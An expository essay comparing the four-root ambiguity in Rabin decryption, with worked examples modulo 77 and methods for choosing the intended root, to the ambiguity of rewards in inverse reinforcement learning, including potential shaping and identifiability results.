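# Rabin decryption and reward inference: choosing among hidden inputs that fit the same observation

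## The question: one observation, several possible causes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Researchers usually write its aims as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is. Different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so even someone who has watched the agent carefully may not know which reward function it has.

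Cryptography has a small, exact example of the same problem. In the encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the intended receiver decrypts a ciphertext and gets four possible messages, only one of which the sender wrote. No published work seems to compare the two problems, so the comparison here draws on two separate literatures.

### Many-to-one functions

A function is many-to-one when at least two different inputs give the same output. Squaring is an example, since 3 and −3 both give 9. Someone who receives only the 9 cannot recover the input, even with more computing power. A method that always answers 3 is wrong whenever the input was −3, and vice versa. A method that picks between them at random will sometimes be wrong whichever the input was.

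The receiver can still hope to find the candidate set, which contains every hidden input that would have produced the observed output. For a function f and an output y, this is every x with f(x) = y, which mathematicians call the preimage or fibre of y. If f squares its input, the candidate set for the output 9 contains 3 and −3.

An ordinary wall clock is ambiguous in the same way. When its hands show four o'clock, the candidate set is four in the morning and four in the afternoon. Later readings from the same clock still leave the choice between morning and afternoon open, but a look out of the window usually settles it. Disambiguation means picking one member of the candidate set using information that the observation does not contain. It is not always needed, since a cook can time an egg by the clock without knowing whether it is morning or afternoon.

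Finding the candidate set and choosing from it are separate jobs, and one can be easy where the other is hopeless.

### A squared number and a pattern of behaviour

In Rabin's scheme, the sender turns the message into a number, squares it, divides by n, the product of two secret primes, and sends the remainder. The receiver, who knows the primes, can compute the remainder's square roots modulo n. There are normally four, so the receiver needs other information to tell which one the sender meant.

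In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer knows an agent's policy and tries to infer its reward function. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Here the hidden input is the reward function, and the many-to-one function is whatever process turns a reward function into a policy.

The environment consists of the states, the actions, and the rules for what each action leads to. The outcome of an action may involve chance, but in the standard model its probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, or to each transition between states. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed. An agent that collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … therefore has a total score of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of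 an action is the expected score that follows from taking it. Reinforcement learning addresses the forward problem of finding a policy with the highest expected score for a given reward function.

The last term is the planner, which many papers call the behavioural model. It is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. The simplest planner always takes an action of the highest value. A noisily rational planner chooses better actions more often, with probability growing exponentially in their value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count these two as standard in the field, along with a planner that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. None of the three explains much of human psychology. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how people's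 preferences relate to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and neighbouring fields.

IRL is the problem of finding the reward function that best explains behaviour, given the environment, the discount rate, an assumed planner, and either a policy or a recording of states and actions. In some versions, the environment's rules or the discount rate are also unknown. The recording never includes rewards, and Kang (2026) says in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this is what makes the problem "inverse".

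### A world with two states

The difficulty appears even in a very small environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go". Staying leaves the agent where it is, and going moves it to the other state. The discount rate is 0.5. The reward R is (0, 1, 1, 0), in the order A-stay, A-go, B-stay, B-go.

An agent that stays at B forever receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a score of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. No policy can score higher, because no single reward in this world exceeds 1. From A, going gives a reward of 1 immediately and moves the agent to B, where it can score 2. Because that score starts one step later, it counts for 1, so the total from A is also 2. The table gives the value of each action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

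| Action | Reward now | Best score afterwards, halved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-stay | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A-go | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B-stay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B-go | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So the best policy is to go at A and stay at B, and a perfect planner does this every time. A noisily rational planner chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how reliable the agent is. With β = 1 the agent goes at A about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 about 99%. The reward is the same for all three planners.

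In the inverse problem, an observer sees an agent that always goes at A and always stays at B, and wants to know which rewards fit this behavior. The observer knows the environment and the discount rate, and assumes the agent plans perfectly. The unknown reward is (a, b, c, d), in the same order as before. Under the observed policy, the score from B is 2c and the score from A is b + c. Going at A is at least as good as staying there exactly when b + c ≥ 2a. Staying at B is at least as good as going exactly when 3c − b ≥ 2d. The candidate set contains every reward that satisfies both inequalities, and there are infinitely many.

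The reward functions that satisfy both inequalities do not all describe the same sort of agent. R is one of them. Another is (0, 0, 1, 0), which rewards only staying at B. A third is (0, −1, 2, 0), which penalizes the trip from A, though the agent still makes it to reach B. The zero reward (0, 0, 0, 0) also satisfies both inequalities, because all policies tie under it and none is better than the observed one.

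Counting policies and rewards makes the result less surprising. This world has only four policies without randomness (two choices at A times two at B), but the rewards that map onto them form a four-dimensional space. Noisy behaviour is more informative because it gives the observer two probabilities, one for each state, but these are still too few to determine four reward values. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar count for environments of any finite size, with the discount rate and the agent's beliefs about the environment among the unknowns. They conclude that without further restrictions, the map from these hidden quantities to the policy has no inverse.

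### The first statements of the problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced IRL in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell formally worked out the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The two inequalities above define that set for the small world, except that Ng and Russell attached rewards to states, not actions. They called degeneracy, meaning that the set is large, a "key issue". According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Ng and Russell were the first to notice this degeneracy, including that the all-zero reward is in the set. In practice, part of the ambiguity comes from short recordings, which show only some of what the agent would do. But the ambiguity remained in the small world even though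 the observer had the complete policy.

Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic for resolving the ambiguity, which is to prefer the reward that gives the observed policy the largest lead over its rivals. A simple version for the small world limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1 and adds up, over the two states, the observed action's lead in value over the other action. The lead is (b + c)/2 − a at A and (3c − b)/2 − d at B, for a total of 2c − a − d. The largest possible total is 4, which requires a = −1, c = 1 and d = −1. The true reward R scores only 2, so the rule does not select it. The rule also leaves b free to be anything from −1 to 1, because b cancels out of the sum. The heuristic turns IRL into a problem that a computer can solve efficiently, but preferring a wide lead is a matter of taste, since nothing about the agent makes a reward with a wide lead more likely to be the true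 one.

### Why anyone wants the reward

The usual reason to infer a reward, though it is hard to identify, rather than copy the observed behaviour is that a copy only works in the situations it came from. Russell argues, in a point Arora and Doshi take up, that a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, whereas the reward still applies and the agent can use it to make a new plan. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so there was hardly any behaviour under a low tax to copy. Economists instead inferred what Danish drivers want from cars and computed how they would respond to a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax. Reward inference also works at scale. For Google Maps, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes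 it recommended were 16 to 24% better by their measure of quality.

A reward also makes it possible to do better than the demonstrator. A copy of a clumsy driver is a clumsy driver, but someone who knows what the driver was after can look for a better way of getting it. (This depends on the planner allowing for clumsiness. An observer who assumes a perfect driver will read the mistakes as aims.)

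Sometimes the purpose of inferring an agent's aims is to know the aims themselves. Russell had models of human and animal behaviour in mind from the start, and Ramachandran and Amir (2007) list knowledge of the rewards as a goal in itself. One of Kang's examples is a health economist who wants to know what trade-off between risk and benefit is implicit in doctors' choices of treatment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a robot that is rewarded according to a human's reward function but doesn't initially know that function. For purposes like these, choosing the wrong reward function from the candidate set is an error even if that function predicts every action correctly.

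### Four views of the ambiguity

The literature supports four views of this ambiguity. The first is that behaviour narrows the reward to a definite family whose members differ by known operations, such as potential shaping (changes to the reward that cancel out along the agent's path), much as a square in Rabin decryption has four roots. The second is that the ambiguity is harmless wherever any matching reward would serve the observer's purpose. The third is that the observer can single out the reward by watching the agent in further environments or by fixing some of the reward values in advance. The fourth is that the real problem is harder than the textbook one, because the planner is also unknown and the observer has to infer it from the same behaviour.

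One can hold more than one of these views at a time. Skalse and Abate describe the family of rewards exactly for each of the three standard planners, and also find it unproblematic as long as the inferred reward is used only in the environment it was inferred from. The views differ on how far a slightly wrong assumption about the planner misleads the observer, and on whether the agent has a true reward at all, as Rabin's sender certainly had a message.

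## Rabin decryption: why four answers come back and how one is chosen

In Rabin's scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key n, but only the receiver holds its two prime factors. RSA, the best-known system of this kind, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978, raises the message to an odd power and keeps the remainder on division by n. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, replaced the odd power with x(x + b), where x is the message and b is a fixed public number. Galbraith (2012), in *The RSA and Rabin Cryptosystems*, points out that setting b = 0, which leaves a plain square, makes the function faster and no less secure. RSA gives every message its own ciphertext, but squaring gives x and −x the same one, and because n has two prime factors, the number of candidates doubles again to four.

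### Arithmetic with remainders

Working modulo n means keeping only the remainder after division by n. Modulo 77, 400 becomes 15, because 400 = 5 × 77 + 15. Likewise, −20 becomes 57, because the two differ by 77. Adding, subtracting and multiplying work as usual, except that each result is reduced to its remainder.

Square roots are harder to find in modular arithmetic than in ordinary arithmetic. Ordinary squares grow with the number, so one can close in on the root of 400 by noticing that 19² is too small and 21² is too large. Remainders don't keep that order. Modulo 77, the squares of 18, 19, 20 and 21 are 16, 53, 15 and 56, so comparing a guess's square with 15 doesn't show whether the guess is too small or too large.

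Let the public key be 77 = 7 × 11 and the message 20. The sender computes 20² = 400, divides by 77 and sends the remainder, 15. An eavesdropper could try every number up to 76, but real keys are far too large for that. In the timing tests in the November 2026 version of Cobbe, Nickel and Schuster's *The Rabin Cryptosystem over Number Fields*, the public key had more than 1,200 decimal digits.

### The four roots of 15

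The receiver knows the primes 7 and 11 and can solve the problem modulo each one separately. If x² leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 77, it leaves 1 when divided by 7 and 4 when divided by 11. Modulo an odd prime, a nonzero square has exactly two square roots, which are negatives of each other. The roots of 1 modulo 7 are 1 and 6, and the roots of 4 modulo 11 are 2 and 9.

With primes this small, one can read the roots off a list, but large primes need a calculation. If a prime p leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do, raising the square c to the power (p + 1)/4 gives a square root of c modulo p. For p = 11 and c = 4, the power is 3, and 4³ = 64 leaves remainder 9 when divided by 11. The formula works because squaring the result gives c × c^((p−1)/2), and the second factor equals 1 modulo p whenever c is a nonzero square modulo p. For other primes, Rabin gave a method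 that takes two random trials on average.

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that each pair of remainders, r modulo 7 and s modulo 11, belongs to exactly one number from 0 to 76. The receiver computes that number as 22r + 56s, reduced modulo 77. This works because 22 leaves 1 modulo 7 and 0 modulo 11, while 56 leaves 0 modulo 7 and 1 modulo 11. Two choices for r and two for s give four numbers.

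| r (modulo 7) | s (modulo 11) | 22r + 56s | Root modulo 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 134 | 57 |
| 1 | 9 | 526 | 64 |
| 6 | 2 | 244 | 13 |
| 6 | 9 | 636 | 20 |

All four numbers square to 15 modulo 77. For instance, 13² = 169 = 2 × 77 + 15, and 64² = 4,096 = 53 × 77 + 15. So the receiver has found all four candidates, 13, 20, 57 and 64, with very little computation, but still has no reason to prefer 20.

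If a message is divisible by 7 or 11, its square has fewer than four roots. For example, 49 has only the roots 7 and 70. With large primes, a sender will almost never choose such a message, and anyone who did could use it to find a factor of n.

### One shape for every candidate set

The number 1 also has four square roots modulo 77: 1, 34, 43 and 76. Multiplying 20 by each of them modulo 77 gives 20, 64, 13 and 57, the same four candidates as before. This works because if u² = 1 modulo 77, then (20u)² = 20² modulo 77. Elia, Piva and Schipani (2013), in *The Rabin cryptosystem revisited*, state that for any message m that shares no factor with n, the candidates are m times the four roots of 1. There are 60 such messages below 77. They form 15 sets of four, and the messages in each set have the same square modulo 77.

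Multiplying by 34 flips the sign of only the remainder modulo 7, multiplying by 43 flips the sign of only the remainder modulo 11, and multiplying by 76, which is −1 modulo 77, flips both.

So anyone can describe the form of the ambiguity before seeing a ciphertext, but knowing a multiplier other than 1 or −1 reveals the private key. In the example, 34 is such a multiplier. The product 33 × 35 = 34² − 1 is a multiple of 77, but neither 33 nor 35 is, so each must be divisible by one of the primes. Here 33 is divisible by 11, and 35 by 7. Elia and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for a public way to label the roots. If the receiver published the roots of 1, a sender could use them to indicate which candidate was meant, but anyone could also use them to factor n.

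### Rabin's proof

Rabin's proof that finding square roots modulo n is as hard as factoring n uses the same algebra. One direction is already clear, because the receiver's method computes the roots from the factors. For the other direction, suppose someone has an inverter, any procedure that takes a square modulo n and returns one of its roots. That person can factor n as follows.

1. Pick a number k at random.
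2. Compute k² modulo n and give the result to the inverter, which returns some root k₁.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of k − k₁ and n. Euclid's algorithm does this quickly by repeated division, without knowing the factors of either number.

With n = 77 and k = 20, the inverter receives k² mod n = 15. If it returns k₁ = 13, then k − k₁ = 7, and the greatest common divisor of 7 and 77 is 7, a prime factor of n. In general, k² − k₁² = (k − k₁)(k + k₁) is a multiple of n. If k₁ is neither k nor −k modulo n, neither bracket is a multiple of n, so one prime factor of n divides the first bracket and the other divides the second.

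If k₁ equals k or −k, the try yields nothing. The inverter receives only the number 15, and given that number, k was equally likely to be 13, 20, 57 or 64. Suppose the inverter always answers 13. Then a user who started from 13 or 64 learns nothing new, while a user who started from 20 or 57 gets a factor. The same split holds for any other answer, so each try succeeds with probability 1/2 and the user needs two tries on average. Galbraith stresses that the inverter can choose its root by a fixed rule instead of at random, because the randomness comes from the choice of k.

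The proof therefore depends on this ambiguity. With a one-to-one function such as RSA's, a person who picks k and submits its ciphertext gets k back, which does not help with factoring. A different proof might exist for RSA, but in 2012 Galbraith still listed the relationship between breaking RSA and factoring as a major unsolved problem in cryptography.

Rabin also proved a stronger version, in which the inverter may work on only a small fraction of squares, such as one in a thousand. The user gives up on each failed run after a fixed time and picks a new k. The expected number of runs rises from 2 to about 2,000, which is still practical if each run is fast. So if factoring is hard, root-finding must be hard for almost every square. Rabin cared about this for commercial reasons, because if one signature in a hundred were easy to forge, a criminal could have a computer search through useful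 messages, such as payment instructions, until it found one whose signature it could forge.

All of this assumes that factoring is hard. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a quantum computer able to factor n could also decrypt.

### The receiver as an inverter

The proof turns any method for finding roots into a method for factoring, and the legitimate receiver finds roots whenever it decrypts. An attacker can exploit this with a chosen-ciphertext attack, submitting ciphertexts of their own making and seeing what the receiver decrypts them to. The receiver might be a server that decrypts whatever arrives and reveals the result in its reply.

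1. The attacker picks 20, squares it modulo 77 and submits 15.
2. The server computes the four roots and has no way of telling which one the attacker started from. It returns one of them, say 13.
3. The attacker computes the greatest common divisor of 20 − 13 and 77, which is 7, and divides 77 by 7 to get 11.

If the server had returned 20 or 57, the attacker would have picked another number and tried again. After a few tries the attacker has the private key and can find the candidates for every past or future message encrypted with the matching public key. Galbraith contrasts this with plain RSA, where a chosen-ciphertext attack decrypts only one message.

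Williams (1985), in *Some Public-Key Crypto-Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, warned of the same danger in his own scheme. Because the proof is constructive, meaning that it gives a method for factoring, an attacker can use that method too. Galbraith reports that Williams thought this seemed inevitable, and that Paillier and Villar later made the remark precise. The trade-off therefore looks real, and it comes up again with most ways of choosing a root.

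### Choosing by meaning

The simplest way to choose is to read all four candidates and keep the one that makes sense. If the message is English text written as a number, the three wrong roots will almost certainly decode to gibberish.

This fails when the message itself looks random. It often does, because in practice people mainly use public-key encryption to send a key for a faster cipher, and a good key is a random number. Williams made the point in 1985: if a message has little or no internal redundancy, the sender has no way to let the recipient identify it. (A receiver who also holds a document encrypted under that key could try all four candidates on it, but the document is then the extra information.)

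### Adding a pattern

If the message has no pattern, the sender can add one. For example, if the sender and receiver agree that every message will end in the digit 0, the receiver can pick out 20 from 13, 20, 57 and 64.

Galbraith analyses a binary version, in which the last l binary digits of every message are ones. The negative of the correct root never fits this pattern, because n is odd, so x and n − x always differ in their last binary digit. Each of the other two roots fits by accident with probability about 1 in 2^l. Decryption therefore fails for about one message in 2^(l−1), which is 1 in 512 for l = 10. For l = 64 it is about one in nine billion billion, so a long enough pattern makes failures irrelevant while adding little to the message length.

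A long pattern also stops the chosen-ciphertext attack. An attacker who submits the square of a number with the pattern gets the same number back, and the server nearly always refuses the square of a number without it. A short pattern doesn't protect the server. Under the rule about the final 0, an attacker can start from 13, submit 15 and receive 20, and the difference of 7 gives the factor as before. The attack succeeds only if one of the two useful roots happens to have the pattern, which takes about 2^(l−1) tries.

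But Rabin's proof depends on the same coincidence. To factor n with a machine that decrypts only patterned messages, someone must keep squaring numbers without the pattern until one of the squares happens to have another root with it, which takes about 2^(l−1) tries. This is manageable when l = 10, but when l = 64 the factoring method in the proof would take too long to be practical. Galbraith concludes that no choice of l gives both a tight link to factoring and negligible decryption failures. Cobbe and colleagues, in a comparison of Rabin variants, also mark a version that relies on redundancy as not equivalent to factoring.

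Losing the proof does not by itself make the scheme insecure. An attacker who finds all the roots and then looks for the pattern can still factor n, so that kind of attack is as hard as factoring. But the proof no longer rules out a method that recovers patterned messages directly and fails on all other squares. For practical use, a long pattern with an incomplete proof seems clearly better than a complete proof and a server that reveals its private key.

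### Two extra bits

The sender can also leave the message unchanged and send a two-bit label with the ciphertext to identify which of the four candidates is correct. The standard choice for these bits is the message's parity (whether it is even or odd) and its Jacobi symbol.

A number has sign +1 modulo a prime if it is a nonzero square modulo that prime, and −1 if it is not a square. The Jacobi symbol of a number modulo 77 is the product of its signs modulo 7 and modulo 11. The nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4 modulo 7, and 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 modulo 11, which gives the following signs.

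| Root | Sign modulo 7 | Sign modulo 11 | Jacobi symbol | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −1 | −1 | +1 | odd |
| 20 | −1 | +1 | −1 | even |
| 57 | +1 | −1 | −1 | odd |
| 64 | +1 | +1 | +1 | even |

No two rows agree in both of the last two columns, so the label "even, −1" picks out 20.

The sender does not know the factors 7 and 11, so cannot fill in the two columns of signs, but can still compute the product of the two signs using rules that resemble Euclid's algorithm and don't require the factors. For 20, the sender first drops the square factor 4, which leaves 5. The law of quadratic reciprocity then allows swapping 5 and 77. Modulo 5, 77 becomes 2, which is not a square, so the symbol is −1.

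The label always works here because of how the multipliers from before change it. Negating a root changes its parity, because n is odd, and flips both signs, which leaves their product unchanged. Multiplying by 34 or 43 flips only one sign, which reverses the product. This depends on −1 not being a square modulo either prime, which holds for primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Other primes require a different label. Elia and colleagues constructed one from fourth powers for primes that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. For arbitrary primes, they note that the receiver could in principle publish a list with one bit for every possible message, but the list would have about n entries.

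Decryption with the two bits never fails, and the proof survives. The cost falls on secrecy and speed. An eavesdropper learns the parity and the Jacobi symbol of the message, and Galbraith notes that computing the symbol typically takes far more work than the single squaring, which was the scheme's attraction. (Even without the label, plain squaring always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is 20 can square 20 and compare. Curing that takes random padding.)

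With labels, the chosen-ciphertext attack no longer depends on luck. An attacker encrypts 20 as 15 with the correct label, "even, −1", then changes the label to "even, +1" and submits the altered ciphertext. The receiver returns 64, because the new label selects a root that is neither 20 nor its negative. The difference between 64 and 20 is 44, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Cobbe and colleagues use this one-bit change to prove that decrypting is as hard as factoring.

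They mainly wanted to extend Rabin's scheme from whole numbers to number fields, which are larger number systems built by adding the root of a polynomial to the fractions. Two bits still suffice there if the two primes remain prime in the larger system. With keys of the same size, decryption in a system of degree 3 took 28 times as long as in the classical scheme, although each message could be three times as long. The three mathematicians describe the extension as mainly of theoretical interest.

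### Williams's encoding

The sender can also put the label into the message. Williams published such a scheme in *A modification of the RSA public-key encryption procedure* (1980), less than two years after Rabin's report, and proved that anyone who can break it can factor n with a few more operations. The scheme needs one prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8 and one that leaves 7, as 11 and 7 do. With such primes, 2 has Jacobi symbol −1, so doubling a number reverses the sign of its symbol.

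To send the message 1, the sender doubles it and adds 1, which gives 3, and computes the Jacobi symbol of 3 modulo 77, which is −1. Because the symbol is −1, the sender multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 6. If the symbol had been +1, the sender would have multiplied by 4. Either way, the result is even and has symbol +1. The sender then squares 6 and transmits 36. Williams also raised the square to a public power, as in RSA, but the simpler version Galbraith describes omits this step.

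The receiver finds the four square roots of 36, which are 6, 27, 50 and 71. Only 6 is even and has symbol +1. It is not divisible by 4, so the sender must have multiplied by 2. The receiver halves 6 to get 3, then subtracts 1 and halves again to get the message, 1.

The ciphertext carries no separate label for an eavesdropper to read. The sender still has to compute a Jacobi symbol, and only about three sixteenths of the numbers below n can be messages, according to the lecture notes *The Rabin-Williams PKC*. This shortens the message by two or three bits. Williams's encoding doesn't prevent the chosen-ciphertext attack either. An attacker can square a number with Jacobi symbol −1 and submit the result. Whenever the receiver decrypts it, the root used to produce the answer has symbol +1 and reveals a factor of n.

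### Allowing only squares

A tidier restriction, named after Blum and Williams, is to allow only inputs that are squares modulo n. In the table of signs, 64 is the only root with +1 under both primes, and it is a square because 8² = 64. If both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, every candidate set with four members contains exactly one square. Squaring then permutes the 15 squares, so no two allowed inputs give the same output, and a receiver who gets the value 15 knows that the input was 64.

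Katz states in *Lecture 8* of his introductory cryptography course at the University of Maryland that the restricted function is hard to invert if and only if factoring is hard. The ambiguity that the proof depends on remains, because the person trying to factor n need not obey the restriction. They can start from 20, submit 15 and get 64 back. The four roots of 15 still exist, and the inverter can't determine which one its user started from. A chosen-ciphertext attacker can ignore the restriction in the same way.

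The restriction limits which messages a sender can transmit. For example, a sender cannot transmit 20, because 20 is not a square modulo 77. This hardly matters when the message is a random key. The sender can pick 8 at random, use its square, 64, as the key, and send 15, which is 64² modulo 77. The method therefore works for random keys, which the receiver cannot pick out by meaning.

A second ciphertext can also supply the missing information, for example when the sender squares the same message under two moduli, but it may help everyone else as well as the receiver. In an exercise from Galbraith, the sender transmits both m² and (m + 1)² modulo n. Only one m fits both values, but their difference is 2m + 1, so anyone can recover m without knowing the primes. For m = 20, the ciphertexts are 15 and 56. Their difference is 41, and subtracting 1 and halving the result gives 20.

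### Signatures, where any root will do

Rabin's report centres on digital signatures, the only application it works out in detail. The common description of him as having proposed an encryption product, with the four roots as a defect that others had to repair, is therefore not quite right. He did discuss encryption, writing that his functions could serve all the purposes that Diffie and Hellman had suggested for public-key functions, and he described how a decoder finds all four roots. But he gave no rule for picking one, and remarked only that being four-to-one "causes only slight modifications in the applications". Williams later wrote that Rabin had "only advocated its use as a signature system".

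For signatures the remark is fair. In Rabin's design, someone who wants to sign a document proceeds like this.

1. Append a random string to the document.
2. Apply a public hash function, which compresses the document and the string into a number c smaller than n.
3. Check whether c is a square modulo n. If not, go back and choose another random string. About one number in four is a square, so this takes four attempts on average.
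4. Use the primes to compute a root x of c, and publish the random string and x as the signature.

Anyone can verify the signature by recomputing the hash and checking that it equals x² modulo n. (Rabin's own version uses x(x + b) instead of x².) If c is 15, then 13, 20, 57 and 64 all pass. There is no original root to recover, because the signer started from c. Any of the four roots is equally good evidence that the signature came from someone who knows the primes. A forger would also need only one root, but Rabin proved that finding one is as hard as factoring.

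The random string also helps protect the factors. Without it, an adversary might submit specially chosen documents for signing and try to learn the factors from the returned roots, much as in the chosen-ciphertext attack. Rabin did not consider this a serious threat, since the hash function already scrambles the documents. He noted that with a 60-bit random string, the adversary has no effective control over which number the signer takes the root of.

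The signer must avoid publishing two different roots of the same c. Someone who sees both 13 and 20 as signatures on 15 can subtract them and factor 77. So although any root is acceptable, the signer should settle on one. In *Standard signatures; signing*, part of the specification of a later signature system, Bernstein defines a single standard signature for each message under a given secret key and requires signers to produce it.

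## First view: behaviour leaves a family of rewards, as a square leaves four roots

Modulo 77, anyone who has one root of a square can get the other three by multiplying it by 34, 43 and 76. The first view of reward inference is that the candidate rewards are related in the same way. If the observer knows the planner exactly, every reward that fits a policy can be reached from any other by a fixed set of changes that don't affect what the agent does. This has been proved for the two standard planners that involve some randomness. Nobody knows a real person's planner exactly, which is the starting point of the fourth view, but assuming that the planner is known lets us work out the most that behaviour could reveal.

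### The noisily rational policy

Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s. In that state, a noisily rational agent takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. Computer scientists call this formula the softmax, and the agent's reliability β its inverse temperature. With β near 0 the agent chooses almost at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect planner.

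With two actions, the probability of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their values. In the small world, R = (0, 1, 1, 0) gives a gap of 1 in both states, so for β = 1 the probability is 73.1%, rounded to 73% earlier.

Adding the same amount c to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the factor e^(βc) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) also proves the converse: if two sets of values give the same softmax probabilities, they differ by a constant. So an observer who knows β can work out the gaps between action values in each state, but not their overall level.

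### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a change to the reward that shifts only these levels. They assign a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to a state s′. This subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the discounted potential of the state it enters.

Almost all of these extra payments cancel. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to

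[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every action available in a state s therefore loses exactly Φ(s) in value. This leaves the differences between action values unchanged, so a noisily rational agent keeps the same policy for any β, and a perfect agent keeps the same best actions.

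The third standard planner, which adds a bonus for unpredictability, needs one more step. Its policy is also a softmax, but its values include the bonuses the agent expects to collect later. They satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + (γ/β) log Σ e^(βQ(s′, a′))],

where s′ is the next state. Subtracting Φ(s′) from every Q(s′, a′) lowers the logarithmic term, before discounting, by Φ(s′) as well. The old values minus Φ therefore satisfy the equation for the shaped reward. Kang, who proves this with the opposite sign for Φ, completes the argument by showing that the equation has only one solution.

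### Two rewards with the same behaviour

If A has potential 0, B has potential −4, and the discount rate stays at 0.5, shaping turns R into R′ = (0, −1, 3, 4).

| Action | R | Added term | R′ | Value under R | Value under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-stay | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A-go | 1 | 0.5 × (−4) − 0 = −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B-stay | 1 | 0.5 × (−4) + 4 = 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B-go | 0 | 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

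The gap between the two actions is 1 in each state under both rewards, so both agents go from A and stay at B 73.1% of the time. (This depends on the discount rate, a point the second view takes up.)

The agent with R′ prefers to stay at B, just as it would under R. Leaving B earns it 4 instead of 3 but puts it at A, where the trip back has a reward of −1. Starting from B, shuttling back and forth forever is worth about 4.67, and staying is worth 6. Under R the same two plans are worth about 0.67 and 2, exactly 4 less in each case. Someone who read R′ as a list of likes and dislikes would conclude that the agent enjoys leaving B more than anything else and dislikes travelling there, yet R gives a reward of 1 for travelling to B and 0 for leaving it.

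With potentials p at A and q at B, shaping turns R into (−p/2, 1 − p + q/2, 1 − q/2, p/2 − q). Setting p = 2 and q = 0 gives (−1, −1, 1, 1), which penalises the agent for being at A and rewards it for being at B, whatever it does there. This is probably how most people would explain why an agent keeps heading for B. Setting both potentials to 2 subtracts 1 from every reward in R.

### Why no other reward fits

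In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that shaping is the only way to change a reward without changing the behaviour of the planner with the unpredictability bonus, given a single known environment and a known discount rate.

Let V(s) be the value of state s to the agent, future bonuses included. For this planner, the softmax formula is equivalent to log π(a | s) = β[Q(s, a) − V(s)], and Q(s, a) is the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives

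R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V(s′)).

The observer knows the first term, and the rest is a shaping term with potential −V. Every reward that fits the policy therefore has this form for some V.

Any choice of V works, which is the less obvious half of the theorem. If we choose a number for each state and put these numbers into the formula, the resulting reward produces the observed policy and has those numbers as its state values. The proof compares the true state values under this reward with the chosen numbers. In the state where the true value exceeds the chosen number by the most, the excess is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. A similar argument shows that no true value is below its chosen number.

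So the policy gives no information about V. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the way an action's value combines its immediate reward with the agent's preferences among future states, since behaviour depends only on the combination. In the small world, the logarithms of the observed probabilities are −0.313 for the better action and −1.313 for the worse one. Setting V to 2.627 in both states recovers R, and setting it to 2.627 at A and 6.627 at B gives R′.

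The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which leaves the logarithm of the policy as the reward. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this reward as a stand-in for the unknown one. It is highest for the actions the agent takes most often, so an agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead. It fits the behaviour perfectly but gives almost no information about the agent's motives. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume a constant V, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted demonstrator. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that, for tasks of fixed length, a common form of IRL becomes equivalent to fitting the policy directly if the observer allows only log-policies as rewards.

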